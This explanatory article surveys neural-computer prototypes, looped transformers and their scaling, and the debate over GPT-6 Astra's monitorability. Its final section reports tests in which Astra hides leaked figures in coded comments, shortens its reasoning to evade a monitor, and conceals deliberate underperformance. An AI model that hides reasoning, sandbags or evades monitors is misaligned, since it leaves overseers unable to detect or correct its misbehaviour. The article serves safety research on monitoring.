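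Zhuge and colleagues built on Wan2.1, an existing video generator. An autoencoder compresses the video into a shorter sequence of latent frames, a transformer removes noise from these, and a decoder turns them back into images. The latent frames serve as the state h. This design fits the two equations only loosely. In one version of the desktop prototype, each latent frame can draw on earlier frames and on those shortly after it, so no separate computation turns h_{t−1} into h_t. A checker would have to decide what counts as a step in such a network before setting up a simulation relation.

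### A terminal and a desktop

The terminal prototype learned from about 824,000 clips of public terminal recordings. Training on them took roughly 15,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors. A second, cleaner dataset came from scripts that typed known commands at a steady pace. The network received the first screen and a written description, and generated the rest of the clip. Descriptions that included the exact text on the screen gave much sharper results than general summaries, partly because they gave the network the text it had to draw.

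To measure accuracy, the researchers ran text-recognition software on up to five frames per clip and counted the single-character edits needed to correct the generated text. If the network draws "unane s" instead of "uname -s", correcting it takes two edits for eight characters, so the score is 75%. On the scripted recordings, average accuracy rose from 3% before training to 54% after 60,000 training steps, and 31% of lines were exactly right. Errors at this rate are serious in a terminal, where a filename with one wrong character can refer to a different file.

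For the desktop prototype, the team recorded about 1,400 hours of random mouse and keyboard activity and 110 hours of Anthropic's Claude carrying out tasks. The network trained on Claude's activity produced video closest to real video, with a distance score of 14.7, compared with 20.4 for training on slow random activity and 48.2 for fast random activity. A full training run took about 15 days on 64 GPUs.

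The network had difficulty drawing the cursor in the right place. Given only the cursor's coordinates, it was correct 8.7% of the time, and a richer encoding of the coordinates raised this to 13.5%. Accuracy rose to 98.7% when the researchers supplied a picture of the cursor at the correct position for every frame. Since the cursor's position is part of the user's input, this figure shows that the network can place a supplied picture accurately, but not whether a click then has the right effect.

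### The arithmetic test

Arithmetic is a better test of computation because the answer is not on the screen beforehand. The researchers sampled 100 simple problems from 1,000 held out of training and checked whether each model displayed the correct result in the terminal.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Wan2.1, the starting point for the prototype | 0% |
| Terminal prototype | 4% |
| Google's Veo 3.1 | 2% |
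| OpenAI's Sora 2 | 71% |
| Terminal prototype with rewritten prompts | 83% |

With 100 problems, the differences between 0%, 2% and 4% could easily be due to chance. The rise from 4% to 83% is far too large for that. The two tests used the same network weights and differed only in the prompt.

Zhuge and colleagues interpret this rise to 83% as evidence that the prompt can steer the network and that the network faithfully draws what it is given, not as evidence that it calculates. A language model that rewrites a prompt can solve the problem itself and include the answer or a strong hint, so a network that only copied the number from the prompt could score just as well. The prototype was also trained to use such answers, since about half of the arithmetic descriptions in its training data contained the correct result, which the researchers had included to teach it to draw results reliably.

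They suspect that Sora 2's 71% has a similar cause, though a stronger underlying model or additional training could also explain it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora 2 answers science questions directly in its generated videos*, the research group Epoch AI raised the same possibility after testing Sora 2 on ten science questions, where it scored 55% and the language model GPT-5 scored 72%. Nobody had confirmed that Sora 2 rewrites prompts in this way.

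One way to check for copying is to delete the answer from the rewritten prompt and leave everything else unchanged. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight other image and video generators, on tasks ranging from copying a word to arithmetic and factual questions. When the rewritten prompts included the answer, the image editor Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 86% and the video generator MiniMax-H3 scored 98.3%. When the answer was deleted, all eight scored 0%. Copying therefore probably explains the terminal prototype's results too, although the prototype was not among the models tested.

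In a separate test, Chu and colleagues decoded the numbers that Qwen-Image-2.1's text module passes to its image generator. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the ten most likely tokens included the start of the correct answer, but the generator drew none of these answers. As with the DNC's block puzzle, finding information in a network's state does not show that the network uses it.

Chu and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch with images as their only input and output. These networks learned arithmetic and could solve word problems if they wrote intermediate steps on the image, so the use of pixels is not itself the obstacle. A network with 130 million parameters solved 78.6% of the word problems this way, while networks that had to draw the answer at once stayed near 1%. The training images showed the correct intermediate steps, so these networks learned from execution traces,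 as the Neural Programmer-Interpreter did. A checker can also read the written steps, which are missing from a video of a terminal that shows only the result.

### Why screen recordings provide no specification

Much of a computer's state does not appear on screen. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) lists the clipboard, unsaved changes, stored files and running processes among the things a screenshot may not show. A saved and an unsaved document may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar.

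Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, call the resulting problem state aliasing. For example, two phones can show the same empty text field while one has "apple" on its clipboard and the other has "pear". If both users choose "paste", the next screens differ, even though the current screens and the actions are the same. The researchers built 800 such pairs in real Android applications, involving files, clipboards, ordered lists and timers.

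A network that sees only the current screen and the action must make the same prediction for both phones. If the two phones are equally common, its best prediction gives each word a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per prediction. More training data or a larger network cannot reduce this loss. A complete record of earlier screens and actions can supply the missing information, but Liu and colleagues found that models given such records sometimes assigned the effect of an operation to the wrong object.

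A neural computer could avoid the problem by keeping the clipboard's contents in h. But training only compares generated screens with recorded ones, so it rewards remembering a fact only if that fact affects a later screen in the same training sequence. NeuralOS was trained on sequences of at most 64 frames, or about four seconds. Its folder test shows that memory can last longer than this, although the training did not ensure it.

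The recordings also do not contain the recorded computer's machine state, so a checker lacks one side of the simulation relation. Zhuge and colleagues logged the terminal's text for some recordings, but they used it only for alignment and scoring, and it leaves out files and processes. Many programs could have produced the same recordings but would behave differently in situations the recordings do not cover. A network that reproduced every recording perfectly might have learned any of these programs.

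For example, when Rivard and colleagues trained NeuralOS only on an AI agent's sessions, it learned to close a window when the cursor moved towards the close button, even without a click. In those sessions a click nearly always followed, so this rule fitted the recordings almost as well as the correct one. Adding random mouse movements helped correct the error, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew how a close button should work.

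A checker could send the same actions to the original operating system and to the network and compare the screens, allowing for differences in timing. This test would be useful, but it would cover only the action sequences tried, and it would be impossible for software that never existed on the original system. For example, Rivard and colleagues trained NeuralOS to open, play and close Doom by adding a Doom icon to desktop screenshots and splicing in recordings of the game. Doom was never installed on the recorded computer, so there was no desktop program whose steps the network should have matched.

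*GUI-CC* (2026) proposes a weaker standard that needs no reference program. It counts a run as consistent if some plausible sequence of hidden states would explain every screen and make every action possible. A run in which a folder vanishes for no reason would fail. A network that consistently follows the wrong rule might still pass, depending on which hidden states count as plausible.

### Four requirements and the separation of running from updating

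Zhuge and colleagues reserve the name "completely neural computer" for a network that meets four requirements. They do not claim their prototypes are general-purpose computers.

| Requirement | Meaning | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Turing complete | For every Turing machine, some initial state makes the network imitate it exactly | A proof, and a memory that can grow without limit |
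| Universally programmable | For every Turing machine, some sequence of inputs installs it in the network's state | A definition of the input language, and a proof that installed programs run as defined |
| Consistent in behaviour | The network's function changes only when someone explicitly reprograms it | A way to identify the installed program in the state, and a proof that ordinary inputs leave it unchanged |
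| Neural in design and language | The network has practical advantages over a conventional computer, such as programming by example | Comparisons on real tasks, since there is no exact criterion to prove |

The third requirement leads to a proposed separation between running and updating. When a user runs an installed routine, the run must not change the network's later behaviour, which only an explicit update may do. For example, once an operator has installed a routine for handling security alerts, the network should apply it unchanged to every later alert. The developers would have to define which state persists, which inputs count as updates, and what record lets someone replay a run or undo a change.

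In a conventional computer, the operating system can protect the memory that holds a program. The hand-built transformer of Giannou and colleagues also protects its programs, which cannot overwrite their own instructions. In a neural computer, programs and data share one latent state, with no marked boundary between them. Checking that the weights are unchanged does not show that the programs are unchanged, because the installed routines are in the state. To show that an ordinary input left them unchanged, a checker would have to show that the state after that input responds to every possible future input as the earlier state would have.

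Without a proof, a developer could still save a copy of h, process some ordinary inputs, and compare how the old and new states respond to a fixed set of test inputs. This would work even if nobody can interpret h, but it could miss a change that affects only an unusual input. Restoring the copy would undo any unwanted change. Because the next screen is drawn at random, an exact replay would also require a record of the random numbers.

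Zhuge and colleagues suggest that gates like those in an LSTM could protect installed routines. The gates would have to close completely, because if a gate keeps 99.9% of a stored value at each step, about 37% is left after 1,000 steps, unless something restores the value.

### The case for learned semantics

A neural computer learns from data what its inputs mean, whereas people define each instruction in a conventional programming language. Zhuge and colleagues regard this as a major advantage. Users could program a neural computer with ordinary sentences, examples or demonstrations. It could also handle tasks that are hard to specify exactly, such as interpreting images or planning under uncertainty. Every use of a computer produces screens and actions that could serve as training data, so such data is far more plentiful than well-written code.

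The team's own experience weakens the argument from plentiful data. They considered collecting videos of computer use from the web but decided against it because of privacy, copyright and the effort of cleaning the recordings. In the desktop experiments, 110 hours of purposeful activity were more useful for training than 1,400 hours of random activity. Learned meanings also make errors harder to define. When a compiled C program gives the wrong result, the language standard helps establish whether the program or the compiler is at fault, but there is no such standard for how a neural computer should interpret a sentence.

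Zhuge and colleagues chose video models as the easiest way to build a prototype, but they expect that larger video models alone will not be reliable enough. They conjecture that a completely neural computer may need an architecture designed for machine computation, with discrete operations, parts that combine in well-defined ways, and computation that can be verified. They say that their experiments do not establish this.

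The error rates of the pixel-only networks give the conjecture some support. The largest network Chu and colleagues trained, with 458 million parameters, still made an error in 3.7% of its steps on text tasks. If errors are independent, it would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 47% of the time, and ordinary programs run for millions of steps. Loom avoids such errors by snapping its state back to exact values, but its designer had to choose every operation. A neural computer would have to learn equally exact operations, and researchers have so far achieved this mainly for small, well-understood algorithms.

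## Looped language models: how the loop is trained and scaled

A looped language model is a looped transformer that writes text. It runs its shared block of layers several times before choosing each token. What each pass does depends on training, which mostly rewards good predictions of the next token, rather than on a designer's decisions, as in Loom. Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that the design became widely discussed in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

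### One update equation

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide their model, Huginn, into an input stage P, a shared block R and an output stage C. The input stage turns the text into vectors e. The shared block then updates a latent state s, which starts as random numbers:

s_t = R(e, s_{t−1})

After r passes, the output stage turns s_r into probabilities for the next token. Huginn has two layers in P, four in R and two in C. With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

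*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which loops over all 24 or 48 of its layers. Its state starts as the embedded text, and each pass computes s_t = R(s_{t−1}), without e. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls this a carry loop and Huginn's type a re-read loop. In a carry loop, the state has to preserve whatever later passes need from the prompt.

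Geiping and colleagues compare the re-read loop to a numerical method that improves an estimate step by step. Such a method has to use the problem's data at every step, or its result depends only on its starting point. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) tested a small re-read model without the repeated input, and the model failed to train. Ouro shows that a carry loop can still work in a different design.

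### The Universal Transformer and adaptive halting

Looping a transformer goes back to Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*. They observed that ordinary transformers often fail at simple tasks, such as copying a string, when the input is longer than those in training. They applied one transformer block repeatedly because recurrent networks handle such tasks more easily.

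The Universal Transformer combined the loop with adaptive computation time, which Graves introduced in 2016 to let a network learn how many steps to spend on each input. According to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), training uses a weighted average of the results of all steps and adds a "ponder cost" for computation. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that many later versions of the Universal Transformer dropped adaptive halting. One known fault was that the gradient for the ponder cost reached only the last step, which biased training. PonderNet later corrected this.

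### Loop counts, gradients and exit rules

Geiping and colleagues wanted Huginn to work with varying numbers of passes, so they drew the number at random during training. The average was 32, with most draws below it and a few far above. They also used truncated backpropagation, which computes gradients through only the last eight passes, so memory use does not grow with the number of passes. The input stage still receives a gradient at every training step because its output enters every pass.

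Zhu and colleagues instead trained Ouro with a fixed maximum, eventually four passes, and added an exit gate. After pass t, the gate gives a probability λ_t of stopping now if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at pass t is therefore

p_t = λ_t · (1 − λ_{t−1}) · … · (1 − λ_1)

and the last pass receives whatever probability is left. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance of having stopped is 20% after one pass, 60% after two, 84% after three and 100% after four. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops as soon as this total reaches it. A threshold of 50% means two passes here, and one of 80% means three.

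The training objective for each token is

p_1·loss_1 + … + p_4·loss_4 − β·H(p)

where loss_t measures the error of the prediction after pass t, and H(p) is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. Without the entropy term, training tends to favour the last pass more and more. Later passes predict better, so the gate gives them more weight, which trains them more strongly and improves them further. In a second stage, the researchers froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only while the latest pass had reduced the loss by more than about 0.005.

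On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored 66% with an average of 2.5 passes and about 67% with all four. A much simpler rule, stopping when the state barely changes, came within one or two points of the trained gate at moderate numbers of passes.

Huginn can stop looping early without a gate. Geiping and colleagues stopped it when two successive passes gave nearly the same probabilities for the next token, and its score on a conversation test fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. Under this rule, it used on average 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so the number of passes is a poor guide to how many calculation steps a question requires.

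### Keeping the loop stable

The first two attempts to train Huginn failed. In the first, each pass made the vectors of different tokens more alike, until they were all the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the looped state and predicted text no better after 32 passes than after one. The third attempt succeeded with additional normalisation and a much lower learning rate, which made each training step smaller. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight passes but cut the number to four because the loss kept jumping.

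Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced one cause of instability by splitting the update into a linear part and the rest:

s_t = A·s_{t−1} + B·e + F(s_{t−1}, e)

Here A and B are matrices, and F contains the attention and feed-forward layers. If F is left out, A multiplies the state once per pass. Over 32 passes, a growth factor of 1.1 grows the state to 21 times its original size, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 3%. In the experiments, runs that diverged had learned an A with a growth factor of at least 1.

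In their model, Parcae, A has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, and a formula keeps them between 0 and 1 whatever parameters the model learns. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, but the unmodified looped model only at the lowest. To reduce jumps in the loss, the researchers also sampled the number of passes separately for each text in a batch. The analysis leaves out F, so it does not prove that the whole loop is stable.

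Factors below 1 have a drawback, because the linear part gradually erases results from earlier passes. Parcae supplies the prompt again at each pass, but it has no separate store for intermediate results. Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StateLoop*, add such a store to a carry loop. Each token has a second vector m, which changes at every pass to

m′ = g·m + (1 − g)·v

where v is new information from the shared block and g, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old vector remains. The model adds a projection of m′ to the input of the next pass.

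Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With 1.4 billion parameters and four passes, StateLoop scored 7.61 and an ordinary carry loop 7.79. Parcae scored 7.87 in the same comparison, so a more stable loop does not always predict better. In smaller models, StateLoop's advantage over the carry loop grew from 0.14 with three passes to 0.30 with seven, as one would expect if the store preserves useful results.

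### Looped models against deeper models

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compares looped models with plain models of the same size and with plain models of the same depth. The table shows the results for networks with a single layer.

| Task | One layer, one pass | One layer, looped | Plain model of equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 passes) | 100% (12 layers) |
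| Following 32 links in a sequence of letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 passes) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Arithmetic problems with many variables | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 passes) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

These tasks need depth but few parameters. Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens and compared looped models with a plain model of 24 layers and one billion parameters. Looped models of the same depth predicted text less well than the plain model, but on reasoning tasks they came much closer to it and sometimes did better.

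Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 35% to 42% with 32 passes through the loop, depending on how strictly answers were scored, and none with one pass. The team also trained the same architecture with a single pass. After 180 billion tokens, that version solved about 2% and the looped version solved 9% to 10%, but the looped version had used far more computation.

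Ouro is the largest of these experiments by training data, with 7.7 trillion tokens. The table compares its smaller version with Alibaba's Qwen3 4B.

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B, four passes | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4% | 59.6% |

Ouro achieved this with about a fifth of Qwen's training tokens. However, the two models learned from different data, and the final stages of Ouro's training included many worked solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop.

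In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on invented biographies and found that looped and plain networks stored about the same amount of information, two bits per parameter. Looping did help the networks combine facts. On nested arithmetic expressions of up to 24 operations, three layers run four times reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for 12 different layers and 11.0% for three layers run once.

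### Scaling laws and the value of one pass

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size, its training data and, for looped models, the number of passes. Prairie and colleagues fixed the number of parameters and studied how best to divide a larger computing budget between passes and training text. The optimal number of passes grew with the budget to the power 0.40, and the optimal number of training tokens with the budget to the power 0.78. With ten times the budget, the optimum is therefore about 2.5 times as many passes and six times as much text. At the largest budget they tested for a 140-million-parameter model, the best looped version scored 16.2 on the Core collection of benchmarks, compared with 15.0 for a version that used the whole budget for more text. At the smallest budget, looping gave no advantage.

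Schwethelm and colleagues fixed the depth instead. They trained 116 models in which every token went through 20 layers in total. Four of these were ordinary layers, and the other 16 were either all different or consisted of a shorter block run two, four or eight times. Their law for the loss is

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_loop)^−α + B·D^−β

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_loop the number inside it, r the number of passes and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, it would be no better than running the block once. The fitted value was 0.46, so running a block four times is about as good as having 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 different blocks.

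By this measure, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like a plain model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as a plain model with one billion. The disadvantage was still present in a test that used about 20 times as much computation as the largest models in the main series.

The value of φ depends on the design. Truncated backpropagation lowered it to 0.38, probably because early passes received too little training. The loss still improved because the computation this saved allowed training on more text. Letting the model mix two parallel versions of its state between passes raised φ to 0.65.

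The two studies are compatible. Additional passes can be a good use of computation when a developer cannot store a larger model, but otherwise different layers are generally a better choice than repeated ones, at least for predicting text. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences on mathematical word problems at the scale they tested, so it is unclear whether looping particularly helps with reasoning.

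### Parameters, memory and computation

Looping reduces the number of parameters needed for a given depth, but it does not necessarily save memory or computation. Besides its weights, a language model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, and each pass through the loop normally adds its own entries. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that many passes can therefore make a model impractical on devices with little memory.

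Schwethelm and colleagues calculated the computing resources needed for models of equal width. The last column shows how many 4,000-token texts a chip with 80 GB of memory could process at once.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Operations per token | Cache per text | Texts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 20 layers | 1,136 million | 2.55 GB | 3.1 billion | 0.71 GB | 105 |
| Eight passes, total depth of 20 layers | 350 million | 0.98 GB | 3.3 billion | 0.71 GB | 108 |
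| Eight passes, total depth of 132 layers | 1,146 million | 2.57 GB | 20.0 billion | 4.71 GB | 16 |

The second model has fewer parameters than the first, so its weights take less memory, but it saves no computation and predicts text less well. The third has the same number of parameters as the first and needs more than six times the computation and cache. When a looped model is said to "match a model twice its size", size usually means the number of parameters. For example, Parcae with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on Core, almost as much as a plain transformer with 1.3 billion (25.5). But it ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so each token went through more than three times as many layers as in a plain model of its own size. Ouro 1.4B needs about as much computation per token as a plain model with five billion parameters.

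Ouro can keep only the last pass's cache entries while it generates an answer, which cuts the cache to a quarter and lowers its GSM8K score only from 78.92% to 78.85%. Keeping only the first pass's entries lowers the score to 18.73%. Ouro still needs the entries from all four passes while it reads the prompt.

Looping can save computing time when it replaces written reasoning. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refine 64 latent vectors in two passes instead of writing out its reasoning. It averaged 63.6% on four programming tests, compared with 63.2% for a model that wrote out its reasoning, and its reasoning phase was about 42 times faster. The method still needed written reasoning during training, because the latent vectors were trained to summarise it.

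### Where extra passes stop helping

Running a looped language model for more passes than it used in training has mostly failed to help it solve harder problems. Prairie and colleagues found that Parcae's improvement levels off near the average number of passes used in training. The remaining benefit shrinks exponentially with each pass, so performance approaches a limit set by training.

Ouro gets worse when it runs for more than the four passes it was trained with. The "Thinking" version in the table had further training on worked solutions. OlympiadBench is a set of problems from mathematics and science olympiads.

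| Passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B on MMLU | 41% | 60% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 66% | 64% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking on OlympiadBench | 19% | 69% | 76% | 76% | 72% | 69% | 39% |

Huginn works over a wider range, probably because it was trained with many different numbers of passes. When it stops improving depends on the task. It needs about 8 passes for HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. On a set of difficult science questions, it levels off after 8 to 12 passes without examples in the prompt and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

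### What loops add in theory

*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) says the Universal Transformer is theoretically more powerful than a fixed-depth transformer because a loop can run for more steps than a fixed stack of layers. This advantage exists only if the number of passes can grow with the problem. Ouro 1.4B runs at most four passes, so a plain model with 96 suitable layers could compute anything it can.

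A model can also perform more steps in sequence by writing intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can imitate T such steps with T passes. Every additional pass increases the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps without readable output.

Zhou and Lu's *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (October 2026) shows how to combine looping with a written chain of thought. Each written token stands for L steps of a chain of thought, and L can be chosen freely within certain limits. The transformer imitates a machine that stores its data in several queues. At every step, the machine takes the symbol at the front of each queue and adds a new one at the back. The looped transformer performs one machine step per pass and writes a token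 only after L passes, whereas an ordinary chain of thought would write a token for every step.

A pass can read only cache entries from the same pass of earlier tokens. Zhou and Lu work within this restriction by choosing queue lengths that are one more than a multiple of L. For example, if L is 4 and a queue holds 9 symbols, the symbol at the front entered the queue 8 steps ago, which is exactly two tokens ago and in the same pass. Attention can therefore find it by always looking two tokens back.

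The construction performs as many machine steps as the version without a loop, but it writes only 1/L as many tokens and needs a context window only 1/L as long. Its weights do not depend on L. The proof assumes that the cache already contains the input in the right arrangement, and Zhou and Lu do not prove that the transformer could produce this arrangement by reading a prompt.

They conjecture that, in real language models, the length of a written chain of thought need not indicate how much sequential computation took place. They also conjecture that such a loop may be hard to train, because predicting the next token gives no direct feedback on the L − 1 steps in between. The text would no longer give a checker a complete execution trace, because it shows only every L-th set of symbols added to the queues. The rest exist only in the cache. Someone who knew the machine's rules and input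 could still rerun the computation, but nobody has such rules for a trained model.

### Do better scores mean that the model executes an algorithm?

A general algorithm also works on inputs longer than the training examples. Length generalisation is therefore a stricter test than a benchmark score, and the evidence from looped models is weak by this standard. In the addition experiment, Saunshi and colleagues trained on sums of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers and tested on sums of 8, 16, 24 and 32. Only the length of 24 was new, and it was still shorter than the longest training sums. Zhu and colleagues likewise tested nested arithmetic at the maximum training length.

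Even a nearly perfect score does not show which method the network uses. In the task with 32 links, the obvious program follows one link at a time, but the looped network solved the task in six passes. It must have combined links, perhaps by doubling the distance covered at each pass, which would take five passes for 32 links. A checker looking for a simulation relation that matches each pass to one step of the obvious program would not find one.

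Another test is to run the loop for extra passes. Once a program has finished, further steps should not change its result. The hand-built transformer of Giannou and colleagues meets this condition because its programs end in an instruction that changes nothing. Ouro loses correct answers when it runs for more than four passes, and Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that its loop has learned "a four-step pipeline" rather than a process that keeps improving. Parcae and Huginn mostly keep their results, though a state that has stopped changing may still give a wrong answer.

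Loops may still be able to learn algorithms. Prairie and colleagues note that, on small synthetic tasks, earlier looped networks benefited from running more passes than they had in training. The step-by-step parity network of Shaw and colleagues also remained correct on sequences twice as long as those in training, although it had learned from execution traces.

A direct test would be to train a language model on problems that need up to a certain number of steps, then test it on problems twice as long with twice as many passes. The model would not have learned a general algorithm if its accuracy collapsed. If accuracy held, the case that it had learned one would be much stronger, but small errors could still build up on even longer problems, as they do in the parity network without snapping.

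## GPT-6 Astra: a looped model in public use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to a press report, it uses a loop, as Ouro and Huginn do. Anyone can download those two models, count their layers and run the loop for extra passes, but Astra is available only as a service, and OpenAI has published very little about its design. The press report started a dispute over whether people can still learn what a looped model is doing by reading what it writes.

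### The report and OpenAI's response

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the claim to one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who called the technique recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer.

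Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that OpenAI cares deeply about being able to monitor its models' written reasoning, and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. Hashim points out that he did not deny that Astra uses a loop. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible. If this paraphrase is accurate, they came close to confirming that Astra uses a loop. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later.

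The release documents did not settle whether Astra is looped. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not architecture, and a later passage mentions "any architectural changes" without naming one. OpenAI published a study of monitoring on 10 November and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, but on 5 December *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

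| Claim | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses a looped transformer | One anonymous source | Reported; Pachocki did not deny it |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's post | OpenAI's statement, with no public figure for GPT-4 |
| Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning | System card | OpenAI's judgement ("quite confident") |

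### How much Astra's written reasoning reveals

A monitor, usually another language model, can search a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called such monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a given system's misbehaviour.

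OpenAI measures monitorability by giving the model a task and then asking a monitor a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a programming problem. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. Its score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

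Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths, both when the monitor had access to only the chain of thought and when it had access to everything. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which were also more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, with some exceptions. In one set of health questions, a change the testers made shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a plausible reason unrelated to the change.

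When the monitor saw only actions, Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler places such as acrostics and image metadata.

The table shows the largest changes. The first and third rows come from AISI's tests for the system card, the others from OpenAI's own.

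| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys instructions about its chain of thought (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such instructions in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Monitor of the chain of thought detects deliberate underperformance that the model tries to hide | nearly 100% | below 11% |

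A time horizon of 30.9 minutes means the model solves about half of the competition problems that take people that long. AISI warns that the figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

The second and third rows measure controllability, the ability to shape the chain of thought on request, for example by alternating capital and small letters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability across leading models and called it reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question it had to answer. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then answered correctly. The question tested factual recall and so needed little reasoning, but nothing in the chain of thought showed how Astra had found the answer.

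When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading only its reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings included no chain of thought at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

However, Astra could not hide long reasoning. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that it needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. It solved some of them, but a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot conceal complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. If so, it can conceal mainly what it can compute without writing anything down.

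### Opaque serial depth

In 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed measuring that limit by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that contains no readable step. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has developed a more specific version of this measure.

Redwood treats the model as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two 32-bit values into one. Gates that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, so the circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each needs the previous one's output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last two. The circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates, because without a limit an enormous lookup table could replace a long computation.

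A written token counts as a readable step if it meets four conditions:

- The developers first trained the model to imitate material that people can understand, such as text, code or images, at that point in the computation.
- Virtually every possible output is a token whose meaning comes from that training. Vectors and newly invented symbols don't qualify.
- Nobody has redesigned or directly trained the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.
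- Training does not send gradients back through the token, which could gradually turn it into a private signal.

These conditions concern where the text comes from, so a chain of thought that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, even if nobody can follow it. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor will understand the text. Redwood accepts this flaw because the conditions let a developer calculate the depth before training begins.

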